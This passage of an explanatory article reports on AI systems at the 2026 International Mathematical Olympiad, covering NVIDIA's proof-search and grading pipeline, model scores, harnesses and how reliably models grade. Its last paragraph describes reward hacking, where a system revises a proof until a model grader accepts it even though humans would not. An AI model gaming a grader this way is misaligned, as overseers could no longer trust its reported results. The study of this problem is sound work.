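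3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the best-graded proofs so far and attaches up to eight critiques to each. Every version then writes four revisions of each proof, for 192 new proofs, which go back to step 2. The search ends after eight rounds at most.
4. Each version can contribute one accepted proof as a finalist. All three versions grade every finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale from 0 to 7, and the system submits the proof with the highest average of these 48 grades.

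The eight instructions are meant to keep the drafts from all following the same idea. One has the model find and prove small lemmas first, another has it compare at least three approaches, and another has it try to break its own argument with extreme cases. A fourth has it look for a quantity that never changes, which is how the short proof of the 2026 Problem 1 works. None of the published experiments isolates the effect of these instructions, so it's unclear how much they helped.

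The system keeps each revision in the same pool as the proof it came from, and in each round it can pick from everything written so far. It can therefore revise a promising first-round draft again in the fifth round.

The final grading uses different instructions from step 2. The model must work out from the problem alone which milestones a full solution has to reach, and divide seven points among them, with at least four for the main ideas. It then gives credit only for what is written, not for what the writer probably meant. This roughly imitates the IMO's marking schemes, which the system didn't have access to.

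If no proof passes all 16 checks, the system submits the best-graded proof in the pool. Without this rule, it would apparently have left Problems 3 and 6 blank and scored 28 points, missing the gold medal.

### The contest run

The three problems of each day ran at the same time and shared the available chips.

| Problem | Points | Round of the submitted proof | GPU-hours until that proof | GPU-hours in total |
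|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 613 | 1,246 |
| All | 30 | – | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The system was fast on the problems it solved. In each four-and-a-half-hour session, its complete solutions, four in total, had passed the final grading within 76 minutes of the start. The other two submissions were ready within 100 minutes, and the system gained no points in the remaining time.

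Across both days, the system generated 2.31 billion tokens and used about 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 530 GPUs running throughout both sessions. The six submitted proofs needed less than a third of that. The system used some of the rest to finish rounds in which a proof had already passed. On Problem 1, for example, the proof came after 12 GPU-hours, but the whole round took 459.

Problems 3 and 6 account for more than half of the total. Their searches ran until the deadline, which implies no proof of either problem passed all 16 checks. On Problem 3, more than 1,100 further GPU-hours produced nothing that the system ranked above a first-round draft.

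### Why use more than one model?

To test the design on problems that no model had seen, NVIDIA's team created Nemotron-IMO-Bench, a set of 200 new olympiad-level problems, with Titu Andreescu, a mathematics educator who writes olympiad problems. Running the full system on all of them was too expensive, so most experiments use 30 problems, 20 from the new set and 10 from recent competitions. In a trial run, the base model had found no acceptable proof for 10 of the 30.

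Three outside models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, graded each result from 0 to 7. If the three grades were within two points of each other, the lowest counted. Otherwise, each model graded again after reading the other assessments, and the lowest new grade counted. The maximum for 30 problems is 210 points.

| Versions used | After round 1 | After round 3 | After round 8 | With fallback |
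|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34 | 93 | 145 | 162 |
| Supervised | 70 | 112 | 147 | 165 |
| Reinforcement | 47 | 109 | 152 | 180 |
| All three | 91 | 167 | 167 | 188 |

The first three score columns count only proofs that the system itself accepted. The last column also counts the best-graded proof for each problem that had no accepted proof.

The base model improved most over the eight rounds, from 34 points to 145. The supervised version started with twice as many points but finished only two points ahead, so search made up for much of the training the base model lacked. The fallback added 28 points for the reinforcement version on seven problems where it had accepted no proof, so many of the rejected proofs were evidently at least partly right.

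All three versions together beat the best single one by eight points, but they used more computing power, producing 384 first-round drafts instead of 128. Moshkov and colleagues therefore compared different ways to use a similar number of tokens on first-round drafts.

| First-round drafts per problem | Tokens (billions) | Jury score (of 210) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 reinforcement | 0.76 | 135 |
| 256 reinforcement | 1.59 | 139 |
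| 128 reinforcement + 64 supervised | 1.55 | 159 |
| 128 reinforcement + 128 supervised | 2.36 | 159 |

Another 128 drafts from the same version added four points. Adding 64 drafts from the supervised version took about the same compute and added 24 points, although those 64 drafts scored only 121 on their own. The two specialists are good at different problems. With 128 drafts from each, the system accepted proofs of 18 problems. For seven of these, the accepted proofs came only from the reinforcement version, and for five, only from the supervised version. Doubling the number of reinforcement drafts produced an accepted proof for just one of those five.

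The difference in training probably explains this. The supervised version learned to imitate another company's model, while the reinforcement version learned to repeat what had already worked for it. Zheng Jiamei (2026), in *英伟达开源 IMO 金牌配方*, an analysis for the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷锋网), points out that 200 drafts that reuse the same few constructions are not 200 independent attempts.

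The case for including the base model is weaker. In the first round, its drafts led to no accepted proof that the specialists didn't also find. The team says it kept the model because its drafts add variety in later rounds, but gives no figures for this benefit.

### Why one low grade blocks a proof

Moshkov and colleagues also tested the rule that all 16 grades must be 1. They took 300 proofs from the run on the 30 problems and counted a proof as correct only if the outside jury gave it 7 out of 7. On that basis, 123 were correct and 177 were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the error rates they report.

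| Graders | Grades of 1 required | Correct proofs accepted (of 123) | Wrong proofs accepted (of 177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 of 8 | 95 | 56 |
| Reinforcement | 8 of 8 | 44 | 22 |
| Supervised | 8 of 8 | 38 | 8 |
| Both specialists | 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 |
| Both specialists | 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 |
| Both specialists | 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 |

The supervised version alone accepted 4.5% of the wrong proofs. Under the rule NVIDIA used at the contest, which required the pair to be unanimous, 1.1% of the wrong proofs were accepted, but 81% of the correct ones were rejected.

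This way of marking makes sense for deciding when to stop a search, though nobody would use it on students. If the system accepts a wrong proof, it finishes the round and writes no more proofs for that problem, so it can lose seven points. Rejecting a correct proof usually wastes only computing time, because the proof stays near the top of the pool. The models can then revise it, and the system can still submit it if nothing better turns up.

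Suppose a round produces ten correct proofs and twenty plausible wrong ones, and mistakes on different proofs are independent. Under the strict rule, the system has an 87% chance of accepting at least one correct proof and a 20% chance of accepting at least one wrong one. If it tolerated two low grades out of 16, the first chance would rise to over 99%, but the second would rise to 98%.

A second grader helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. The reinforcement version rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the supervised version had accepted. Adding the base model as a third grader rejected only two more proofs, both correct. The counts are small, and the uncertainty ranges for 4.5% and 1.1% overlap, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

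The team also tried to save computing power by discarding weak drafts early. This variant graded each draft three times instead of up to 64, and kept only the top 32 drafts for revision. The team replayed an earlier run and looked at problems where revision had produced an accepted proof. In 44% of these cases, the variant would have discarded the draft that led to the proof. Human experts checked 14 of the proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct. The other was for a problem whose statement was missing assumptions.

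Two more elaborate kinds of revision didn't help either. In one, a model collected lessons from all the attempts at a problem and passed them on to the next round. This was faster at first, but after ten rounds it had produced accepted proofs for 42 of 51 problems, compared with 44 for the simple method. The other combined the useful parts of four proofs, and after one round it had solved 22 of 47 problems, the same number as revising one proof at a time.

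### Errors that all the graders shared

The jury gave less than full marks to two of the 25 proofs that passed all 16 checks in the test. One lost one point for a minor formality. The other got 0 points because it wrongly assumed that reordering columns leaves the problem unchanged, and a counterexample shows that its answer isn't optimal. All three versions of Nemotron had given this proof full marks eight times out of eight, so no stricter voting rule among them could have rejected it.

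The same assumption fails on Problem 6 of 2025, because reordering the columns can cut a tile into pieces. Making it there would turn every arrangement of holes into the diagonal and seem to prove the wrong answer of 4048 tiles.

Two model-based estimates of the contest entry's score, both about 32 points, reflect a milder error of judgement. One came from the system's own grades in step 2, the other from the outside jury after the contest. The four complete solutions account for 28 of these points, so each set of models gave the proofs of Problems 3 and 6 about four points in total, twice as many as the official graders did.

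The models had therefore correctly identified these two proofs as far from complete, but they gave the partial work too much credit. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. The official marking schemes may also have been stricter about partial credit than a model could predict without seeing them. The mistake didn't stop either search early, so the system lost points on Problems 3 and 6 mainly because it failed to find proofs, not because it failed to check them.

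Zheng argues that graders built on one base model share its misunderstandings, so further votes from them add little. He recommends adding checks that are likely to make different errors, such as graders built on other base models, programs that search for counterexamples, and formal provers for parts of an argument. The proof that reordered the columns supports this, since the outside jury caught an error that was missed in all 24 Nemotron grades. At the contest, however, models from three other companies overestimated the same two proofs by about the same amount, so counterexample programs and formal provers may be more useful than different base models.

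Shared errors also affect the test of the 16-grade rule. The jury decided which of the 300 proofs were correct, so a flawed proof that both the jury and the specialists accepted would count as a correct acceptance. The true rate of wrong acceptances could therefore be higher than 1.1%.

The team let the searches for Problems 3 and 6 continue after the deadline. Problem 3 didn't improve, but after 8 hours and 25 minutes, in the eighth and last round, the system found a better proof of Problem 6, though it still didn't pass all the checks. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave this proof 4 of 7 points, which would have raised the total by three points to 33. Those unofficial points took another 610 million tokens and 890 GPU-hours, more than half of what all six submitted proofs had needed.

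### What others can reuse

NVIDIA published the two specialist models on 3 September 2026 under a licence that permits commercial use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*, which describes the reinforcement-learning version, links to the training recipe, the contest code and the submitted proofs. In October, the company published *One Model Family, Two Gold-Level Results* (2026), which reports the IMO score and a gold-level result at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the equivalent contest in programming.

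NVIDIA recommends at least eight of its B200 chips, with about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total, to run a single specialist, and the contest system used three models of this size. Zheng concludes that the release opens up the code but leaves the power with whoever owns the chips. This is fair for anyone who wants to repeat the contest run. But people can use the proofs, the 200 problems and the 414,890 training examples without a data centre, and other groups can train much smaller models on the examples.

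## General-purpose models on the 2026 problems

NVIDIA's system began each problem with 384 drafts and ran on hundreds of chips. Within days of the 2026 contest, people were getting higher totals from single models that anyone could pay for or download. The investor Deedy Das ran seven models on the six problems, and three of them scored 42:

| Model | Developer | Access | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
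| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Paid | 2.5 hours | $51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Paid | 3.8 hours | $20 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Free to download | 17.4 hours | $31 |

The next model scored 28. In MathArena's test on the 2025 problems, the best model already public at the time of the contest had averaged 13.3 points.

All the totals in this section are unofficial. The IMO's coordinators did not mark the proofs, so each score depends on who or what did. Four other tests have more detailed descriptions of how the models were run and graded.

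### Claude Opus 5 without tools

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after the second exam. The *System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, describes a test on the IMO problems. The model's training data ends in May, so it can't contain the solutions.

The model had no tools and no harness. It received a problem with instructions to write a rigorous, self-contained proof. It could produce up to 256,000 tokens, about eight times the limit that Huang and Yang had to work around in 2025. If an attempt ran out of tokens, Anthropic repeated it with the model set to think less, which happened with one solution.

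Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem, 24 in all. A model had written a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked the schemes against published solutions. Three judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview) marked every solution separately, and a solution counted as correct only if all three accepted it. They accepted all 24. Human experts then marked the first solution to each problem and gave all six full marks.

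Two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored its own proofs too high in MathArena's test on the US olympiad. The human marks are therefore important, though they cover only a quarter of the solutions. Anthropic chose in advance which solution the experts would see, so it could not pick the best one.

The other 18 solutions are evidence of reliability. A model that solves each problem nine times out of ten would have only an 8% chance of getting 24 out of 24, though it would score 42 on about half of its attempts at the whole paper. If the judges were right, Opus 5 is probably more reliable than that. It received no second request to check or revise its work, although it could do some of that within its own reasoning.

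### A gold-level score for 12 cents

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) examines how cheaply a model can reach the gold cutoff of 29 points. Cline makes a coding agent, which is a harness that lets a model work with files and programs. For this test, Cline gave each of eight models only the problem, an instruction to submit its strongest complete solution, and a tool for submitting it.

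| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
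| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs blind to which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The graders had a marking scheme and reference solutions, including some in Lean. Cline also checked the run records for web browser use.

DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion of them for each token. It is about the size of the dots3-note model that RedNote released and a tenth the size of Kimi K3. It scored 30 points, the same as the official score of NVIDIA's contest system.

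But the two scores of 30 aren't equivalent. NVIDIA's system submitted one proof per problem, while Cline ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem. The 12-cent figure covers only the best run. NVIDIA's system had four complete solutions and two points for partial work, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had three complete solutions and nine points for partial work.

Moshkov and colleagues found that model graders had overrated this kind of partial work in NVIDIA's entry. DeepSeek V4 Flash would have missed gold if official graders had given it two points fewer. It is fair to conclude that a very cheap model can solve Problems 1, 4 and 5, but the gold-level total is much less certain.

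### Which problems were hard for people

The next table shows four national teams' scores on each problem, out of 42, and how many of the teams' 24 members in total got full marks. China finished first, the United States second, Britain equal eighth and Australia 28th.

| Problem | China | US | Britain | Australia | Full marks (of 24) | Median contestant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 24 | 7 |
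| 2 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 35 | 27 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 36 | 23 | 7 |
| 5 | 42 | 38 | 41 | 26 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 36 | 30 | 11 | 7 | 10 | 0 |

The team scores come from the IMO and the British Mathematical Olympiad. The medians come from Cline and cover all contestants. The median total was 16, the same as Qwen's.

People and models mostly found the same problems hard. Problem 2 is a geometry problem and Problem 3 is the stick-cutting game. Problem 6 is about a sequence that starts with a whole number greater than 1. Each new term is the smallest number larger than the last that shares a factor with every earlier term, and the task is to prove that the gaps between terms repeat in a fixed cycle. Only GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on all three problems in Cline's test.

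Problem 5 is the main exception. The median contestant got 2 points on it, while seven of the eight models got 7. It asks for all functions f from positive numbers to positive numbers such that, for all x and y,

√((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x·f(y)).

The first step is to set x = f(y), which makes both outer expressions equal to f(y), so the middle one must also equal f(y). This gives f(f(y)) − f(y) = f(y) − y, so the second application of f adds the same amount as the first. The rest of the proof shows that this amount doesn't depend on y. Substitutions like this are standard in olympiad algebra, so the models had probably seen thousands of similar solutions, while a contestant has to find the right substitution under pressure and then avoid errors in the algebra.

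### Problem 3 and a plan that almost works

Fewer of the 24 contestants got full marks on Problem 3 than on any of the other five problems. Five contestants got exactly 4 points on it, perhaps for proving one half of the result, either that Liu Bang can always get at least 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) of the stick or that Xiang Yu can always stop him from getting more.

Xiang Yu's strategy is the part that is easy to get wrong. In the common plan, he repeatedly cuts the longest unpaired piece, either in half or so that one part matches the second longest. Each cut creates a pair of equal pieces, of which each player will get one, and leaves one fewer unpaired piece.

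Chen's counterexample is a stick of length 31 with pieces of

12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09.

Liu Bang made four cuts, so Xiang Yu also has four. To prove the formula, Xiang Yu must keep Liu Bang's lead to at most 1. There are 16 ways to carry out the plan, and the best of them goes like this:

- Halve 12.80, which leaves 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09 unpaired.
- Halve 6.42, which leaves 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09.
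- Cut 5.35 into 4.34 and 1.01, which leaves 2.09 and 1.01.
- Halve 2.09, which leaves 1.01.

Liu Bang therefore leads by 1.01. He gets 16.005 of the 31 units, when the formula allows him only 16.

The plan fails because it accounts only for pairs of pieces. Xiang Yu can reply well by comparing groups. The pieces 6.42, 4.34 and 2.09 add up to 12.85, which is close to 12.80, so he can cut 12.80 into 6.42, 4.34 and 2.04, and halve 5.35. This takes three cuts and leaves Liu Bang ahead by 0.05. RedNote's section above gives the general proof that two sufficiently close groups always exist.

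A plan that misses by 0.01 will pass most tests on examples. Chen doesn't attribute such a plan to any particular model, but it may explain some of the models' partial scores on this problem.

### The same model in a better harness

Most of the tests so far compare different models. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) also compares the same model in different harnesses. It reports tests of five models in the developer's web interface, the developer's own coding agent, and AutoFyn, a harness made by the company SignalPilot Labs.

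AutoFyn works in rounds. An organising agent assigns other agents to explore the problem, plan a proof, write it and review it. At the end of a round, the harness closes the conversation and starts a new one with only the saved notes and files. This keeps old reasoning from building up over a long run, and the notes record which approaches have failed.

The harness also tries to refute statements in the proof. If the proof includes a bound, AutoFyn searches small and extreme cases for a counterexample, and it checks calculations with algebra software. Like RedNote's Python programs, these checks can expose a wrong step but can't prove that a step is correct. They are weaker than Lean verification, but they don't depend on a model's assessment of its own work.

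A proof got 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if any essential step was missing. Minor flaws apparently led to small deductions, since most totals do not correspond to a whole number of solved problems. A leading model other than the one that wrote the proofs audited each run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The audits and reviews took place after the runs had ended, so the models could not learn from the grades.

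| Model | In the developer's agent | In AutoFyn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 |

The scores of the last three models are averages over three runs. With the harness, all three moved up to gold level, GLM 5.2 from bronze and the other two from silver. None of them solved Problem 3, the hardest, in any of their 18 runs, which limited their scores to 35 points. With the harness, they earned nearly all the points on the other five problems, and Claude Opus 4.8 came within a third of a point of the limit.

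Hasan and colleagues don't claim to know which feature of AutoFyn produced the gains. The harnesses also differed in how long they ran, which tools they had and what they could look up. The last difference is a particular concern because Chen's solutions were online the day after the contest. However, a model that had found such solutions would presumably have solved Problem 3 too, so copying probably doesn't explain the weaker models' gains.

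Chance may explain some of the difference. GLM 5.2 solved the problem in about 14 of 18 attempts instead of about 9, and the other two models each gained about three solutions. Any one of these gains could be partly luck, but luck is less likely to explain all three.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a second study of harnesses, used Lean. In its system, HOA, one agent writes a solution and another reviews it against the original problem. The reviewer sees the solution but not the writer's reasoning, so it is less likely to make the same mistake. It can send back criticism but can't edit the solution. The writer can look up facts in a small reference library. A program compares the finished Lean theorem with a trusted statement before the kernel checks the proof.

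The trusted statements came from Axiom Math, the company behind AxiomProver. A problem counted as solved only if Lean accepted the proof, with no partial credit. For comparison, the team ran the same models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a setting that keeps it working towards a goal.

| Model | Solved in Codex | Solved in HOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 4 |
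| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 4 |

The gain is again uneven, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not benefit from the extra review. HOA also used more computing power than a single agent. Zhang and colleagues say that the new problems rule out leakage, but they concede in their limitations section that contamination remains possible with closed models. Contamination is a greater concern here than in the July tests because the paper appeared in October, three months after Axiom published its Lean solutions.

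Their provisional results on 50 Putnam problems show how large the effect can be when a proof has to be in Lean. Kimi K3 solved 1 problem with a single direct request, 4 in a coding agent and 47 in HOA. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3, 46 and 50 in the same three setups. In a direct request, a model must write the whole Lean file without seeing an error message, and one wrong name is enough to fail. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about a model's mathematical ability, and much of the harness's benefit comes from letting the model correct its code.

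There is also evidence that a harness can help very little. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes a system that worked on 50 olympiad-level problems from the third AIMO competition, with one chip and a five-hour limit. The system asked a model for many answers to each problem and took the most common one. In over 23 experiments with three models, using different strategies across the attempts never helped, because random variation already made their errors different enough and the weaker strategies lowered accuracy.

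These results are compatible with the gains from AutoFyn and HOA. A reviewer can point out an error for the writer to fix, while a vote can only choose among finished answers. The gains seem to come from new information about what went wrong and enough time to use it.

### Why Kimi K3 gets both 35 and 42

Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's run and 35 in Cline's. In the HOA study it solved four problems with one harness and all six with the other. The tests measured somewhat different things, so these results are not necessarily inconsistent.

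The grading standard explains part of the difference. In Cline's test, Kimi K3 earned 28 points for four complete solutions and seven for partial work on Problems 2 and 6. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it would have scored four out of six, the same as in Codex. GLM 5.2 received no partial credit in Cline's test, where it scored 21, and it scored almost the same, 20.7, in the developer's agent under the stricter standard.

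Graders who are supposed to use the same 0-to-7 scale can give very different scores. Ospanov and colleagues report a proof that averaged 2.94 points with one set of grading instructions and 7.00 with another.

The harness and the amount of computing probably explain much of the rest. Das spent about $31 on Kimi K3, about six times what the model's best run in Cline cost. Das also spent about six times as much on GPT-5.6 Sol and three times as much on Claude Fable 5. Some of the extra money may have paid for repeated attempts, but it could also have paid for longer reasoning. Cline's harness initially had bugs that kept some models from submitting their work properly. The company fixed the bugs and reran the models, so an earlier version of its table would have understated what those models could do.

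The tests count attempts differently, which affects the scores. If a model solves a problem half the time and scores 0 otherwise, its average score is 3.5 out of 7, but its best score in three attempts averages 6.1. Cline reported the best score on each problem, AutoFyn's figures for weaker models are averages, and Anthropic required every solution to pass all three judges. A 42 under Anthropic's procedure is therefore stronger evidence of reliability than a 42 under Cline's.

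The remaining explanation is chance, which can easily account for a difference of a point or two. Claude Fable 5 scored 41 in Cline's test, one point below its other results, and lost that point on Problem 3. This difference is too small to suggest that Cline's setup weakened the model. Kimi K3's seven-point gap is harder to explain by chance, especially since Cline had already selected the model's best attempts.

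Newer models have since replaced most of those in these tests. Vals AI's *IOI leaderboard*, which ranks models on problems from the programming olympiad, includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on this leaderboard, compared with 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and uses less than a quarter as many tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored the maximum of 42 on the 2026 IMO problems, so GPT-6 Astra could not score higher on them.

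## Whether scores from different years can be compared

The best AI total at the IMO rose by one solved problem each year, from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, but the problems, the marking and the working conditions also changed each year. A volunteer who helped grade the 2025 contest wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that an exact comparison with 2024 is "essentially impossible" because the exam varies so much.

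### A scale for difficulty

Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems on the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale, or MOHS. Ratings go up in steps of 5, from 0 (too easy for the IMO) to 60 (too hard for any school student to solve in an exam). The table follows the definitions of each level in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025). The last column refers to Google DeepMind's two systems in 2024, and to Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model in 2025.

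| Rating | Meaning | Problems | Solved by AI that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very easy for an IMO problem | 2024 P1, 2025 P1 | Yes |
| 10 | Easy | 2024 P4 | Yes |
| 15 | Students from the top ten countries solve it comfortably | 2025 P4 and P5 | Yes |
| 20 | Medium-easy | 2025 P2 | Yes |
| 25 | Medium, could trouble members of top teams | 2024 P2, 2025 P3 | Yes |
| 35 | The hardest that should appear as Problem 2 or 5 | 2024 P5 | No |
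| 40 | No country should get full marks | 2024 P6 | Yes |
| 45 | Only a handful of students solve it | 2024 P3 | No |
| 50 | Brutal, among the hardest ever set | 2025 P6 | No |

Epoch AI used these ratings to argue that the 2025 gold medals showed little new. Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or below, and one was rated 50. Since 2000, only the 2001 exam also had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other IMO problems have a rating of 50.

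The students' marks are consistent with the ratings. A commenter in *Maxproof*, a discussion thread started by ilreb (2026), quotes a blog's analysis of the official statistics. Among all Problems 3 and 6 since 2000, Problem 3 of 2025 was by far the easiest by average score, and Problem 6 of 2025 was the fourth hardest. The most common total that year was 35, which 46 students scored.

Chen's ratings can be used to estimate how much the paper alone can change a score. A system that solved every problem rated 25 or lower and got no points on the rest would have scored 21 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. From 2000 to 2025, its total would have ranged from 14, in 2006 and 2017, to a perfect 42 in 2001.

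Comparing ranks partly corrects for differences in difficulty between years, because a harder exam lowers the students' scores too. With 28 points, DeepMind's systems would have placed 59th among the 609 students in 2024. A score of 35 would have tied for 27th among 630 students in 2025, and a score of 42 would have tied for first among 666 in 2026. Easier exams therefore can't explain the whole rise in AI scores unless the students also became much weaker.

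However, neither ranks nor MOHS ratings are designed for machines. Chen calls the ratings personal opinions and means them for well-trained students. Chen's guidelines suggest a rating of 20 for a problem that is easy for anyone who knows Dirichlet's theorem on primes and hard for everyone else, because some contestants won't know the theorem, but a language model will have learned it in training. Long routine calculations also raise a rating, even if a program can do them easily. AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 by working through many cases, but failed on the snail problem, rated 35.

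### How hard was the 2026 paper?

For 2026, the students' marks are the best guide to difficulty, but Chen warns that marks can be misleading. In 2017, students averaged 2.304 points on Problem 2 and only 0.042 on Problem 3, yet Chen gives both the same difficulty rating, 40. In Chen's view, many students spent so long on Problem 2 that they had no time for Problem 3, and a generous marking scheme inflated the scores on Problem 2. A system that works on all three problems at once doesn't lose time for one problem by working on another.

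With that caution, the 2026 exam looks fairly ordinary. The median contestant solved Problems 1 and 4 but got at most two points on any other problem, so the exam had more of the medium and hard problems that the 2025 exam lacked. RedNote's perfect score shows that systems that write in prose can solve hard olympiad problems, a question Epoch AI had to leave open.

A score of 42 in 2026 doesn't show that the same system would have scored 42 a year earlier. Only six students fully solved Problem 6 in 2025. In 2026, at least eight solved Problem 3 and at least ten solved Problem 6, counting only five national teams in the IMO's tables. The 2025 problem also remained hard for AI systems. Maxproof, a system described in a June 2026 paper, scored 7 on each of the first five problems of 2025 and 0 on the sixth, according to the *Maxproof* thread.

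The medals are even less comparable than the points. Seed-Prover in 2025 and NVIDIA's system in 2026 both scored 30, each with four complete solutions and two points for partial work. Seed-Prover's score was at silver level and NVIDIA's at gold level because the gold cutoff fell from 35 to 29, so the difference in medals is not evidence that NVIDIA's system was better. A student with 30 points would have ranked below 72nd in 2025 but in the top 40 in 2026.

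Even in a single year, the same total can reflect different abilities. Two students on the team that finished 38th in 2026 both scored 29 points. One solved Problem 2 and got nothing on Problem 3, while the other did the reverse.

### What official marking adds

In 2024, Gowers and Myers had fairly little to judge, because Lean had already checked AlphaProof's proofs. Marking the prose proofs of 2025 required much more judgement, and the grading arrangements were disputed. Google DeepMind (2025) said that IMO coordinators had graded its results "using the same criteria as for student solutions". But the volunteer grader called any claim to official grading that year a misrepresentation "at best", and also described an AI company's employees asking for marks on the spot.

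The grader doesn't name the company, and the IMO's president confirmed Google's 35 points. Both accounts could be accurate if coordinators applied the same criteria they use for students but didn't follow the full procedure.

In a blog post under the name vEnhance, Chen, a coordinator in both years, describes what that procedure adds. For the snail problem of 2024, the first draft of the marking scheme took most of a day. The coordinators first solved the problem themselves, then proved that every strategy with three attempts has to fit a certain pattern, so they knew what correct solutions would look like before they had seen any. They set one point for the main idea of the easier case and one for that of the harder case, where the first monster is at the edge. Most scripts received 0, 1 or 7.

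No marking scheme covers every case. On Problem 3 of 2025, a student could give an example of a bonza function that is correct except for f(2) = 8, which is impossible because f(2) must divide 2² = 4. Chen wishes the scheme had covered this mistake. Graders working alone might take off different amounts for it, such as one point or two, so the coordinators discuss such cases and try to treat every student the same.

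The marking schemes also differ in strictness. Chen calls the scheme for Problem 3 of 2025 harsh and the scheme for Problem 2 of 2017 unreasonably generous. A point for partial progress therefore takes more mathematics to earn in some years than in others.

Marking arrangements matter much less for the three headline totals of 28, 35 and 42 than for NVIDIA's 30. The headline totals consist of four, five and six complete solutions, with no partial credit. A complete proof earns seven points under any reasonable scheme, and anyone can read the 2024 and 2025 proofs. NVIDIA's score includes two points for partial work, without which it would have missed gold. By the time of that result, the IMO's own graders were marking the AI entries.

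### How well models grade

Many other scores come from models used as graders, so any comparison with official results depends partly on how accurately those models grade. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of tests with separate parts for short answers, full proofs and the grading of proofs. Its automatic grader for short answers is 98.9% accurate. Its proof grader's scores correlate with those of human experts at 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The paper still recommends using human experts when the stakes are high.

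Models did much worse on the 48 solutions with planted errors that Ospanov and colleagues used. On their measure of agreement, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and a grade four points off is penalised 16 times as heavily as a grade one point off.

| Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two human experts with each other | 0.76 |
| Models with a marking scheme and a reference solution | Below 0.70 |
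| Models with neither | At most 0.53 |

The last row is closest to what NVIDIA's system had to do at the contest, where its graders had no official marking scheme and scored two proofs too high.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because correlation ignores a constant error. If experts give four proofs 0, 1, 2 and 5 points and a model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the model's total is eight points too high. In Ospanov and colleagues' tests with standard instructions, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.4 points too many per proof, even when it graded each one 16 times and the most common grade counted. Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 too many, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.6 too few. Over six such proofs, Gemini's error would add about eight points, more than the difference between scores of 28 and 35.

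The planted errors were also harder to grade. The human experts' grades correlated at 0.89 with each other, lower than the model grader's correlation with experts on IMO-Bench.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that IMO-Bench's grader can be less accurate on AI proofs, and treats disagreement between it and human graders as a possible sign of reward hacking. A system that revises a proof until a model accepts it may produce one that convinces models but not people. Medallists, problem writers and mathematicians therefore marked one full run of each of the study's two main models.

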